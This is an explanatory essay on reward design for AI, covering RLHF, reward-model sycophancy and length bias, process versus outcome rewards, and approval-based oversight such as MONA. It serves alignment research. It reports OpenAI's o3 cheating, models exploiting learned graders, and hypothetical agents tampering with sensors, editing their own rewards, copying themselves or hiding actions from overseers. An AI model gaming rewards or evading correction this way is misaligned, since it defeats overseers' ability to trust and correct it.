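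A person hired to carry boxes across a room will normally walk around a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that the employer would object to a broken vase, that others would think it careless, and that a court might make the worker pay for it. Laws and social norms fill in much of what the contract leaves out. They don't guide a robot rewarded only for moving boxes, so the same omission can lead it to break the vase.

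Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that use these outside rules to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do. This is more ambitious than adding penalties to the reward. It would help with damage the designer never thought of, but the system would have to follow the unwritten rules as well as understand them. OpenAI's o3 cheated even though it could tell METR that a plan to cheat went against the user's wishes.

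## What do human preference judgments reward?

People can often recognise good work without being able to write down what makes it good. Preference-based training relies on this ability. People compare pairs of outputs, a program learns a reward from their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. People may choose an output for how the agent acted as well as for what it achieved.

### From choices to a reward

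In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that this method could work for complex tasks, such as training a simulated robot to do backflips. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but a person can easily tell which of two attempts looks more like one. The person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip, called it a tie or said they couldn't tell. The robot learned from about 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour.

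A neural network called a reward model gives each output a score $R$. Training adjusts the network until its scores predict people's choices as well as possible, on the assumption that the chance of someone preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance of choosing A is 73%. If people choose A three times out of four, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 1.1. The predictions depend only on the difference, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change them.

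The agent trains on these scores and produces new clips for people to compare. New comparisons matter because the agent may start to behave in ways that the reward model wasn't trained on. In a test with computer-generated choices, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. Their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on endlessly.

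Companies now use the same approach to train language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training also includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, the model tries to maximise the average of

$$R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

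where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is its starting version. With $\beta = 0.1$, making a reply 20 times as likely as before costs about 0.3 points. This limits how far the model will go to exploit a mistake in the scores.

According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), the standard reward model gives its score only at the end of a reply. The choices it learns from usually come from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

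### Is style part of the product?

A patient who asks how to take a medicine needs an answer they can follow, so a correct answer that confuses them has failed. Clarity is part of what the designer wants to achieve here, whereas a chess program's designer doesn't care how elegantly it wins. The maxim that a reward should specify what to achieve, not how, therefore gives no reason to keep clarity out of the reward.

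Other features can sway judges without making the reply better. A longer reply may contain more information or just repeat itself. Headings may help the reader find something or only make the reply look organised. People may enjoy flattery, but someone asking whether their business plan will work usually needs to know if it won't.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often people and reward models preferred replies that researchers had altered to add features like these. The paper's measure of mismatch was above 50% for vague language and jargon, but only about 15% for structure, so the reward models' preference for well-structured replies was fairly close to people's. The mismatch was also substantial for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, although overall the reward models favored agreeable replies about as much as people did.

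These biases therefore have at least two sources: people's own tastes and a reward model's mistakes in learning them. More careful judges would help with the first but might do little about the second.

Of the features that preference judgments reward, length has been studied the longest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) calls it a primary form of reward hacking, citing 2023 research by Singhal and colleagues, and reports that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer replies in the original judgments. But people sometimes want a long reply, and two methods for reducing the influence of length more than doubled reward models' failures on prompts where people preferred the longer one. Both methods also made the models less accurate overall.

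The evidence on sycophancy is more worrying, because a reply that agrees with the user can be false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used a set of prompts containing a misconception, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for a significant share of the prompts.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong answer when the user suggested it, on questions the model otherwise got right.

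| Reward model | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% |

The researchers then tried to remove the pattern of internal activity that separates agreement from disagreement. On a third set of questions, this cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate from 36.5% to 16.0%. But AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate on school mathematics rose to 88.7%. These figures are for reward models, and a chatbot trained with one wouldn't necessarily give in as often.

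### Writing the criteria down

Designers can also use a rubric to state which kinds of manner they want. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. For example, a reply about medicine might earn 3 points for the right dose and 1 for plain language, and lose 2 for agreeing with a user's mistake. Anyone can read these weights and object to them, which is much harder with the millions of numbers inside an ordinary reward model.

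In one experiment in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's model Gemma compared replies according to Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The researchers then fitted the weights of a rubric to Gemma's choices. Sycophancy got a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

The written principle had evidently failed to keep this bias out of Gemma's judgments, but the rubric revealed it. The researchers fixed it by refitting the weights without allowing a positive weight for any undesirable behaviour. Penalising sycophancy made the system less sensitive to users' stated opinions. A rubric can also make some biases harder to learn by leaving out the information they depend on, an approach the researchers studied with gender discrimination.

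Rubrics can still reward length by accident. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a case in which 90.2% of the weight was on things a reply should contain, and longer replies tended to meet more of these criteria. Suppose a teacher's rubric gives a history essay one point for each cause of a war it mentions. The rubric will favour an essay that lists every possible cause over one that explains the main cause well. Each mention is a solution hint, because the teacher values it only as a sign of a good explanation.

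### Do people judge results or decisions?

When people compare clips of an agent acting over several steps, they may consider what each is likely to lead to. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people's choices depend on how good the agent's decisions were, as well as on the reward it collected during the clip.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move and starts five moves from its destination. In clip A it makes two moves towards the destination, and in clip B it makes two moves away. It loses 2 points in both clips, so a judge who only added up the rewards would have no preference, but most people would probably choose A.

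Regret captures this difference. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V_*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the clip} + V_*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V_*$ is the best return the agent could still get from a situation. The best return from the start is −5. After clip A, the van needs at least three more moves, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After clip B it needs seven, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If we use minus the regret as the score in the formula for choices, the chance of someone choosing A is 98%.

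The two accounts also differ when luck is involved. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made money, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. Regret in its general form depends on an action's expected return, so buying the ticket adds regret whether or not it wins.

Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared short drives by a van on a grid and already knew how much each event was worth. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. With these errors, regret typically gave the choice people made a probability of about 57%, and summed reward about 54%, so neither account predicted individual choices well.

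*SP3O* (2026) notes that the regret account requires judges to know or estimate how good each action was. That requirement is reasonable for a van on a small grid but much less so for an unfamiliar task, where a judge may not recognise the best move.

What people judge also depends on what they are asked. Christiano and colleagues told their judges to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they saw. Although these instructions seemed to ask about results, the judges in a racing game tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, even before the agent had passed it. Their choices in effect gave the agent a useful hint, and it did better than one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own score.

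*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox et al., 2025) tested whether the wording of the question affects people's choices, with nine people per question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly towards summed reward, compared with asking which path people preferred. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge paths that way.

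People judging a decision also have to make assumptions about what the agent can do next. A short road along a cliff is a good choice for an excellent driver but a bad one for a driver who swerves. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a self-driving car doing well and showed others a video of it crashing. Participants who saw the crash later preferred cautious driving slightly more often than those who saw the car do well, but neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video.

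In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent that made random moves half the time. When the simulated judgments assumed the agent would act perfectly, it learned to walk near cliffs and averaged a return of −8.45. It averaged −7.36 when the judgments accounted for its random moves.

### Mistaking advice for a reward

If people judge decisions, their choices show how the agent should act, but the usual training method treats them as showing what it should achieve. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the consequences.

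The reward model then learns each action's advantage, which is the negative of its regret. For the van, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. Using them also makes learning very easy, because it is the same as Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping with the ideal potential.

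In practice, a reward model learns the advantages only approximately, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether all its scores are too high. Suppose it gives each of the van's moves 1.5 points too many. Its predictions of which clip people prefer stay the same, but a move towards the destination now earns 1.5 and a move away loses only 0.5. The van gains a point each time it moves forward and back, so it can collect more reward by repeating this forever than by arriving.

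Knox and colleagues looked for this problem in 1,080 training runs on small grids. They compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the optimal policy ended the task and whether looping earned positive or negative reward. The mistake is often harmless, but it can make an agent avoid finishing its task or finish too soon.

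Most RLHF for language models avoids the problem because it treats each reply as a complete episode and doesn't add up scores over a conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that the same code works whether we call the score a reward or an advantage. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds regret into the training method. An AI agent that added up learned scores over hundreds of actions would be more exposed to the problem.

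Advantages can also go out of date. If the van's usual road closes, a reward of −1 per move is still correct, and the van can learn a detour. But a reward model that learned advantages from the old map will penalise the first move of the detour, and more driving won't correct the penalty.

### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton object in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that most human preference judgments are "prejudgements". For example, an expert who rates a health assistant's advice does so before anyone has followed it. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover better strategies that the experts fail to appreciate.

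"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes replacing human preference judgments with "grounded" rewards, which are signals that come from the agent's environment. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can still supply the signal if they are reporting a consequence. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to predict.

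AlphaGo's move 37 supports the objection, since a human judge comparing it with an ordinary move might well have preferred the ordinary one. But Silver and Sutton go too far when they say that relying on prejudgement usually creates an "impenetrable ceiling". People can recognise achievements they couldn't produce themselves, as they did with the robot's backflips. The limit is what judges can recognise, and it is tighter in medicine than in gymnastics. Some safety researchers regard this limit as an advantage.

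Grounded rewards can also be hints about how to achieve a goal. Silver and Sutton suggest using a user's step count as a reward when the goal is fitness, but taking steps is only a means to fitness. Exam results have the weakness that Holmström and Milgrom described in paying teachers for test scores, which can lead teachers to neglect skills the tests don't measure.

Silver and Sutton propose letting the user guide the reward. A neural network would choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would be used to correct the network over time. The reward would still ultimately depend on human judgment, but people would be judging results they had experienced.

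Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI may well learn mainly from experience, but argues that this plan would not make it safe. An agent rewarded for the step count on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and stop them from changing its goals.

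Byrnes's second argument is about the value function, which an agent uses to choose between plans before it receives any reward. The value function may misjudge a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Normally the reward corrects the mistake afterwards, but that may be too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward.

Byrnes also expects that adjusting rewards by trial and error will stop working once an agent can foresee a correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing. If he is right, user feedback won't fix Silver and Sutton's plan, because feedback works only while users can see the problem and still change the reward.

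The boat in CoastRunners and o3's cheating support the first argument well. The rest is mainly a prediction about agents that plan much better than those of 2025. None of this shows that preference judgments would solve the problem. Byrnes thinks that when today's chatbots seem kind, it is mostly because they learned from human writing, not because RLHF found the right reward.

### When is a preference a hint?

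We can test whether a preference breaks the maxim by asking whether the judge would change their mind after seeing the consequences. Someone comparing two summaries for clarity has already seen the result, because the text is the result. Their choice specifies what the agent should achieve, and it makes how the summary reads part of the outcome.

A doctor comparing two exercise plans can't yet see which one makes people fitter. If the doctor chooses the plan that looks more effective, the choice is a prediction, and training on it rewards a hint about how to improve fitness. But if the doctor rejects a plan because it would humiliate the patient, that judgment would stand even if the plan worked. The doctor is setting a requirement on the means, which the maxim doesn't forbid.

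People comparing two responses often judge both what each one achieves and how it does so, and a single score can't separate these judgments. For a computer program, a designer could test whether it works and ask people only whether the code is readable. Advice is harder to test because its consequences may take months to appear. If a chatbot praises a weak business plan, the user may remain satisfied with the reply until the business fails.

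## Should a language model's reasoning steps be graded, or only its answers?

It is much easier to reward a model for solving a mathematics problem than for giving business advice, because a program can check a mathematical answer at once. Language models usually write out their working before they answer, so designers can reward the working as well. Researchers call a reward for the working a process reward. Whether it breaks the maxim of rewarding what a model achieves, not how, depends on why the designer wants to grade the steps.

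### One problem, two rewards

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) quotes a model's solution to a problem about someone who goes out three times a day and uses two face masks each time. The task is to find how many masks the person uses in two days. The model correctly works out that 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the right answer.

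The table compares this solution with two others. The outcome-only reward is 1 for a right answer, and the process reward is the share of correct steps.

| Solution | Outcome-only reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 masks a day for 2 days, so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 masks a day and "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 masks a day for 2 days, so 6 × 2 = 14 | 0 | 0.5 |

The outcome-only reward treats the first two solutions alike, and this process reward treats the last two alike.

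The wrong step does little harm here because the arithmetic is right. It would be worse if a model simplified 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. This gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 16/63 into 1/3. Rewarding only the answer to the first problem would make the model more likely to use the method again.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school word problems. One version learned to imitate solutions written by people. Another started from five worked examples. It generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated this for several rounds.

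| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |

The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, but the version trained on results made more mistakes in the steps leading to right answers. The rates of these mistakes are rough, because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. If we count only mistakes that both raters found, the rate is 7.9% for the version trained on results and 4.8% for the other. If we count mistakes that either rater found, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

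The first version learned by imitation, so this comparison didn't test a process reward. In another experiment, people marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and a reward model learned from these marks to grade each step. After the language model was trained with this step grader, 3.8% of its right answers contained a wrong step. The share was similar, at 3.4%, when the reward model had learned only from final answers.

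The second reward model had apparently learned to check steps, although its training data didn't mark which steps were wrong. Its predictions agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where a wrong step is less likely to make the result wrong than it is in mathematics.

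Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for grading steps. They worked at OpenAI and collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems. Their grader estimates the probability $p_i$ that each step is correct, and scores a whole solution by multiplying these:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

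A solution with nine steps at 0.98 and one at 0.1 scores only about 0.08, so one bad step is enough to sink it.

For each of 500 test problems, the grader chose the one it rated best from 1,860 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The grader was also tested on 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions to each. There it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

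The two graders had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were the same and only the type of label differed. The grader trained on step labels did better again. They think step labels help because they show where a mistake is, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there is one. They think Uesato and colleagues found a smaller difference because that study used far fewer step labels, about 10,000.

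However, Lightman and colleagues never used the grader's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. A grader can be good at choosing among ordinary solutions and still overrate strange ones, which a model might learn to write if the grader's score were its reward.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers and format

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose not to use learned graders for reasoning tasks, as it explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and received a reward with two parts:

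$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one for mathematics, and on test results for programming. The format reward required the model to put its working between two markers, but no part of the reward depended on what the working contained.

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it checked its steps and tried alternatives more often. DeepSeek had expected that reasoning patterns defined by people might limit what the model could discover. That concern is one of the main reasons for keeping solution hints out of a reward.

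DeepSeek gives three reasons for not using a step grader. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect on a large scale. Third, a model trained on a learned grader's scores "inevitably" learns to exploit the grader, and retraining the grader requires more resources.

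Only the first two reasons are specific to grading steps. The third applies to any learned grader, and DeepSeek also avoided learned graders of final answers for these tasks. DeepSeek agrees with Lightman and colleagues that step graders are good at ranking finished solutions. It also says that its own failed attempts don't prove the approach can't work.

The reasoning steps of DeepSeek's R1-Zero were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek trained the next model, R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In its tests, this slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek accepted the reduction because people prefer readable reasoning, so it was rewarding how the model reached its answers as well as whether they were right.

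### Progress or validity?

A process reward can measure either how much a step helps the model reach the right answer or whether the step is valid reasoning.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for measuring how much a step helps. They use a second model, which they call the prover, to finish the solution many times from the point before the step and from the point after it. If $P_h$ is the prover's chance of reaching the right answer after step $h$, the reward for that step is

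$$r_h = P_h - P_{h-1}$$

For example, if the prover succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts before a step and 7 of 10 after it, the step's reward is about 0.3. Setlur and colleagues train a grader to predict these differences, so the prover doesn't have to run every time.

A very strong prover can succeed from almost anywhere and a very weak one fails from everywhere, so neither one's chances of success show whether a step was useful. If the prover is the model being trained, the progress reward adds nothing, because standard training already uses the same differences to assign credit. The model itself is a good choice if it gets several attempts at each problem and keeps the best, though even a prover weaker than the model can help.

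Training Google's Gemma 2 models with progress rewards as well as the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 6% compared with using a learned outcome reward, and required a sixth to a fifth as many samples. Earlier step graders trained on automatic labels had improved results by only 1–2%.

Progress rewards are solution hints because they are forecasts of the outcome. Over a whole solution, exact progress rewards add up to the final result minus the prover's chance of success at the start, so they have the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged. But Setlur and colleagues train the model by crediting each step only with its own progress, which also pushes the model towards steps that suit the prover. They keep the outcome reward so that the model can surpass the prover.

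Progress and validity often go together, but they can come apart:

| Step | Chance of a right answer | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A correct calculation that the solution needs | Rises | Yes |
| Restating the question | Stays the same | Yes |
| Correct algebra that leads to a dead end | Falls | Yes |
| Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | Rises | No |

Setlur and colleagues accept that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the right answer. An earlier paper, *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), makes the opposite point, that graders that check correctness may overlook where an unfinished solution is heading.

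Human labels can mix whether a step is correct with whether it helps reach the solution. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark a step if it contained false information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Lightman and colleagues had separate labels for correct steps that made progress and correct steps that didn't, but counted both as good when they scored solutions. Counting only the first kind as good changed the result by less than one percentage point.

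Whether valid reasoning steps are a requirement in their own right depends on what the designer wants. A pupil learning fractions needs every step to be valid, even if invalid steps would lead to the right answer. Someone who only wants a number, and can check it, doesn't need valid steps, so rewarding them is just a hint about how to get the number.

Much of the dispute about process rewards overlooks the difference between helping a model find right answers and making its reasoning valid. R1-Zero's scores are good evidence that a strong model can learn to find right answers without hints from a step grader, but they don't show that its working is sound enough for a textbook. Setlur and colleagues show that such hints can speed up learning, but not that they make the model's reasoning more valid.

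### How much could step rewards help?

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that training with process rewards can require far fewer checks than training with outcome rewards. Suppose a response consists of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), each with $k$ options, and only one response is correct. If the starting model is no better than guessing, training with outcome rewards may require about $k^N$ checks in the worst case, and no other method that uses only outcome rewards can do much better. Process rewards reduce this to about $N \times k$, leaving out other factors. For the 20 two-option choices described earlier, $k^N$ is 1,048,576 and $N \times k$ is 40.

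Outcome rewards are enough when the starting model sometimes finds the correct response. If it does so with probability $\alpha$, the number of checks grows only in proportion to $1/\alpha$. A success rate of 1% therefore multiplies the number of checks by about 100, which is manageable. This fits R1-Zero's success, since its starting model could already solve some competition problems.

The proof uses a simplified model in which training changes only the last layer, and it assumes a clear margin between the correct next token and all others. The process reward must also indicate without error whether the response so far matches the correct one. Anyone with such a checker could find the correct response by trying every option for each token in turn. The theorem shows how valuable perfect information about the steps would be, but a learned grader provides much less information.

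### Small models in practice

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared mixtures of the two rewards on a model with only half a billion parameters, using the same school word problems as Uesato and colleagues. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for using far too many steps.

| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Right answers |
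|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The process reward led to more right answers even on its own. But it drew on complete reference solutions, while the outcome reward used only the final numbers, so the comparison partly measures the value of extra information. The process reward also probably included the outcome to some extent, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the answer.

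According to the abstract, process-only training also made the steps more valid, but the paper's results show the reverse. On 45 questions, a judging model rated the reasoning valid in 22% of solutions after process-only training, 40% after outcome-only training and 60% with the 0.9 mixture. Models trained only on the process reward wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. In this small test, rewarding matches with the reference steps helped guide models to the answer but was a poor way to ensure sound reasoning.

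A different approach is to use a step grader only when all the model's attempts at a problem have failed, since the model then can't learn from the outcome reward. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) report in *VeriGate* that a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of problems in one set and 82.9% in a harder one.

VeriGate rewards right answers as usual when some attempts succeed and others fail. If every attempt fails, it turns to a learned step grader. Each step $j$ then gets credit for the scores of that step and all later ones,

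$$c_j = r_j + r_{j+1} + \dots + r_S$$

where $r_j$ is the grader's score for step $j$ and $S$ is the number of steps. VeriGate compares this credit with the average for the same problem, so the model gains nothing from a trick that adds the same amount to every step's credit.

The table gives the average percentage of right answers over six mathematics tests.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
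|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Step grader only | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

The gains are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues describe them as about 20% and 12%, which are averages of the relative improvement on each test. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single test. Another method that rewarded only right answers reached 26.6.

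The results of training with the step grader alone support DeepSeek's worry about exploitation. On a set of hard problems, the grader's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers barely changed. A second step grader, not used in training, gave the resulting solutions an average score of only 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the first. But the larger model lost only about one percentage point on the six tests, so "inevitably" may be too strong, at least if it means serious damage.

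Step labels may also become easier to obtain. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader that reasons in writing before it judges a solution. The grader was trained on only 3,200 solutions labelled by outcome. A version with 4 billion parameters scored 77.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding wrong steps. A version built for longer reasoning scored 85.2, higher than an earlier step grader with 72 billion parameters. This weakens DeepSeek's objection about labels, but a grader that scores well on a test may still be exploitable in training.

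### Formal proofs

Formal proof largely removes the conflict between rewarding results and rewarding valid steps. Mathematicians can write proofs in a computer language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The checker would reject a proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, because no general rule allows that step, even though the answer is correct. A reward that depends only on whether the checker accepts the proof is an outcome reward, but a model can earn it only with valid steps. Checking only the final number against an answer key would also reward correct answers reached by invalid steps.

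This reward is still sparse, since a proof that lacks one step earns nothing. The checker can confirm each step, but this doesn't measure progress, because a model could rearrange the same equation forever without making a mistake. Designers who want faster learning may therefore add an estimate of progress, which is still a hint.

The outcome reward is also not quite exact, because someone has to translate the problem into the formal language. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If the translator overlooks this, a model could earn the reward with a valid proof of a statement that is false in ordinary arithmetic, much as a program can pass badly written tests. An accepted proof may also be too long or obscure for anyone to learn from it why the theorem is true.

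### Tasks without a checker

Most tasks have neither a proof checker nor an answer key. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek uses fixed rules wherever they can verify an answer and a learned reward model elsewhere, for example in creative writing. The company considers the rules more reliable because they are harder to exploit.

When training R1, DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the model's reasoning. The harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning, because harmful content can appear there. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

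Uesato and colleagues suggest a general rule of rewarding outcomes when they can be measured reliably and completely, and grading the process otherwise. For example, a designer can measure the power use and area of a computer chip, but grading each decision in its layout would take detailed expert knowledge.

The rule is harder to apply when the answer and the reasoning are both hard to check. A medical diagnosis may take months to confirm, and judging the reasoning behind it requires a doctor. A grader trained on mathematics would be cheaper, but its skill may not carry over to medicine, law or biology. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which provides examples of flawed reasoning for testing such graders, treats this as an open question. In mathematics, a grader can usually point to the step where a solution goes wrong, but a legal argument can contain only true statements and still fail because it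 leaves out the precedent that decides the case.

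## Is it safer to reward approved means than outcomes?

Silver and Sutton want AI agents to find strategies that human experts would not have approved in advance. Some safety researchers want training to prevent that. They worry that an agent trained on outcomes may find a plan its overseers neither understand nor want, and that the overseers won't notice because the plan scores well. If the overseers instead reward each step for how promising it looks before they see the result, the agent gains nothing by searching for plans they couldn't follow.

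This differs from grading a language model's reasoning to get more right answers, because designers who do that usually still reward the answer too. It also differs from a fixed prohibition, because an overseer can reject a step for a reason nobody anticipated.

### From approved actions to approved processes

In 2014, AI researcher Paul Christiano described "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when other moves are better.

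Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm in an agent rewarded for actions its overseer approves of. An agent with the wrong goal may have a reason to hide the problem from the people who could fix it. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent acts carelessly, and people will probably notice. He also hoped that overseers could improve along with the agents they judge.

The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if it drives across, and its overseer knows whether it will collapse. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that will collapse, the expected rating of driving falls to about −9 and the agent takes the detour.

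The research organisation Ought applied similar thinking to whole systems, under the slogan "supervise process, not outcomes". Its *The spectrum* (2022) compares two ways to build an adviser for business decisions. The first is to train the adviser on business returns, so it learns to recommend what looks good in hindsight. The second is to train it to imitate actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine them.

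Ought gives two reasons for preferring foresight. Many important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over thirty years, produce results too late to train on. Outcome measures also can't fully separate what is good from what seems good, so a capable system may eventually raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. People already trust some things because of how they were made. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen many similar telescopes work.

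Ought concedes that training on outcomes can almost always improve a system on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way replaced more structured ones. Ought would accept a little outcome-based training in systems that otherwise follow steps people understand.

### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, turned the idea into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent multi-step exploits, in which an early action earns little by itself but sets up a high reward later.

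Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the whole return that follows it, including all later rewards. MONA credits the action only with

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the approval, the overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

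For example, suppose an agent has to write ten tests for a sorting program and then write the program. Its reward for the program is the share of its own tests that the program passes. It can write ten varied tests, of which its honest programs pass 80% on average. Or it can write the same test ten times, using a list that is already in order, so that a program that returns the list unchanged passes every test. The overseer notices the repetition and slightly lowers the score for those tests, but doesn't realize that a program could pass them without sorting anything.

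| Tests | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the program | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours the easy test unless the overseer scores it below −0.10. MONA favours the varied tests because of a difference of only 0.02. MONA removes the agent's reason to make the tests easy, but it doesn't make the agent honest at the second step, where returning the list unchanged would still earn full reward if the tests were easy.

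Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence only the action's immediate result, its reward, and the overseer's approval.

### What the experiments found

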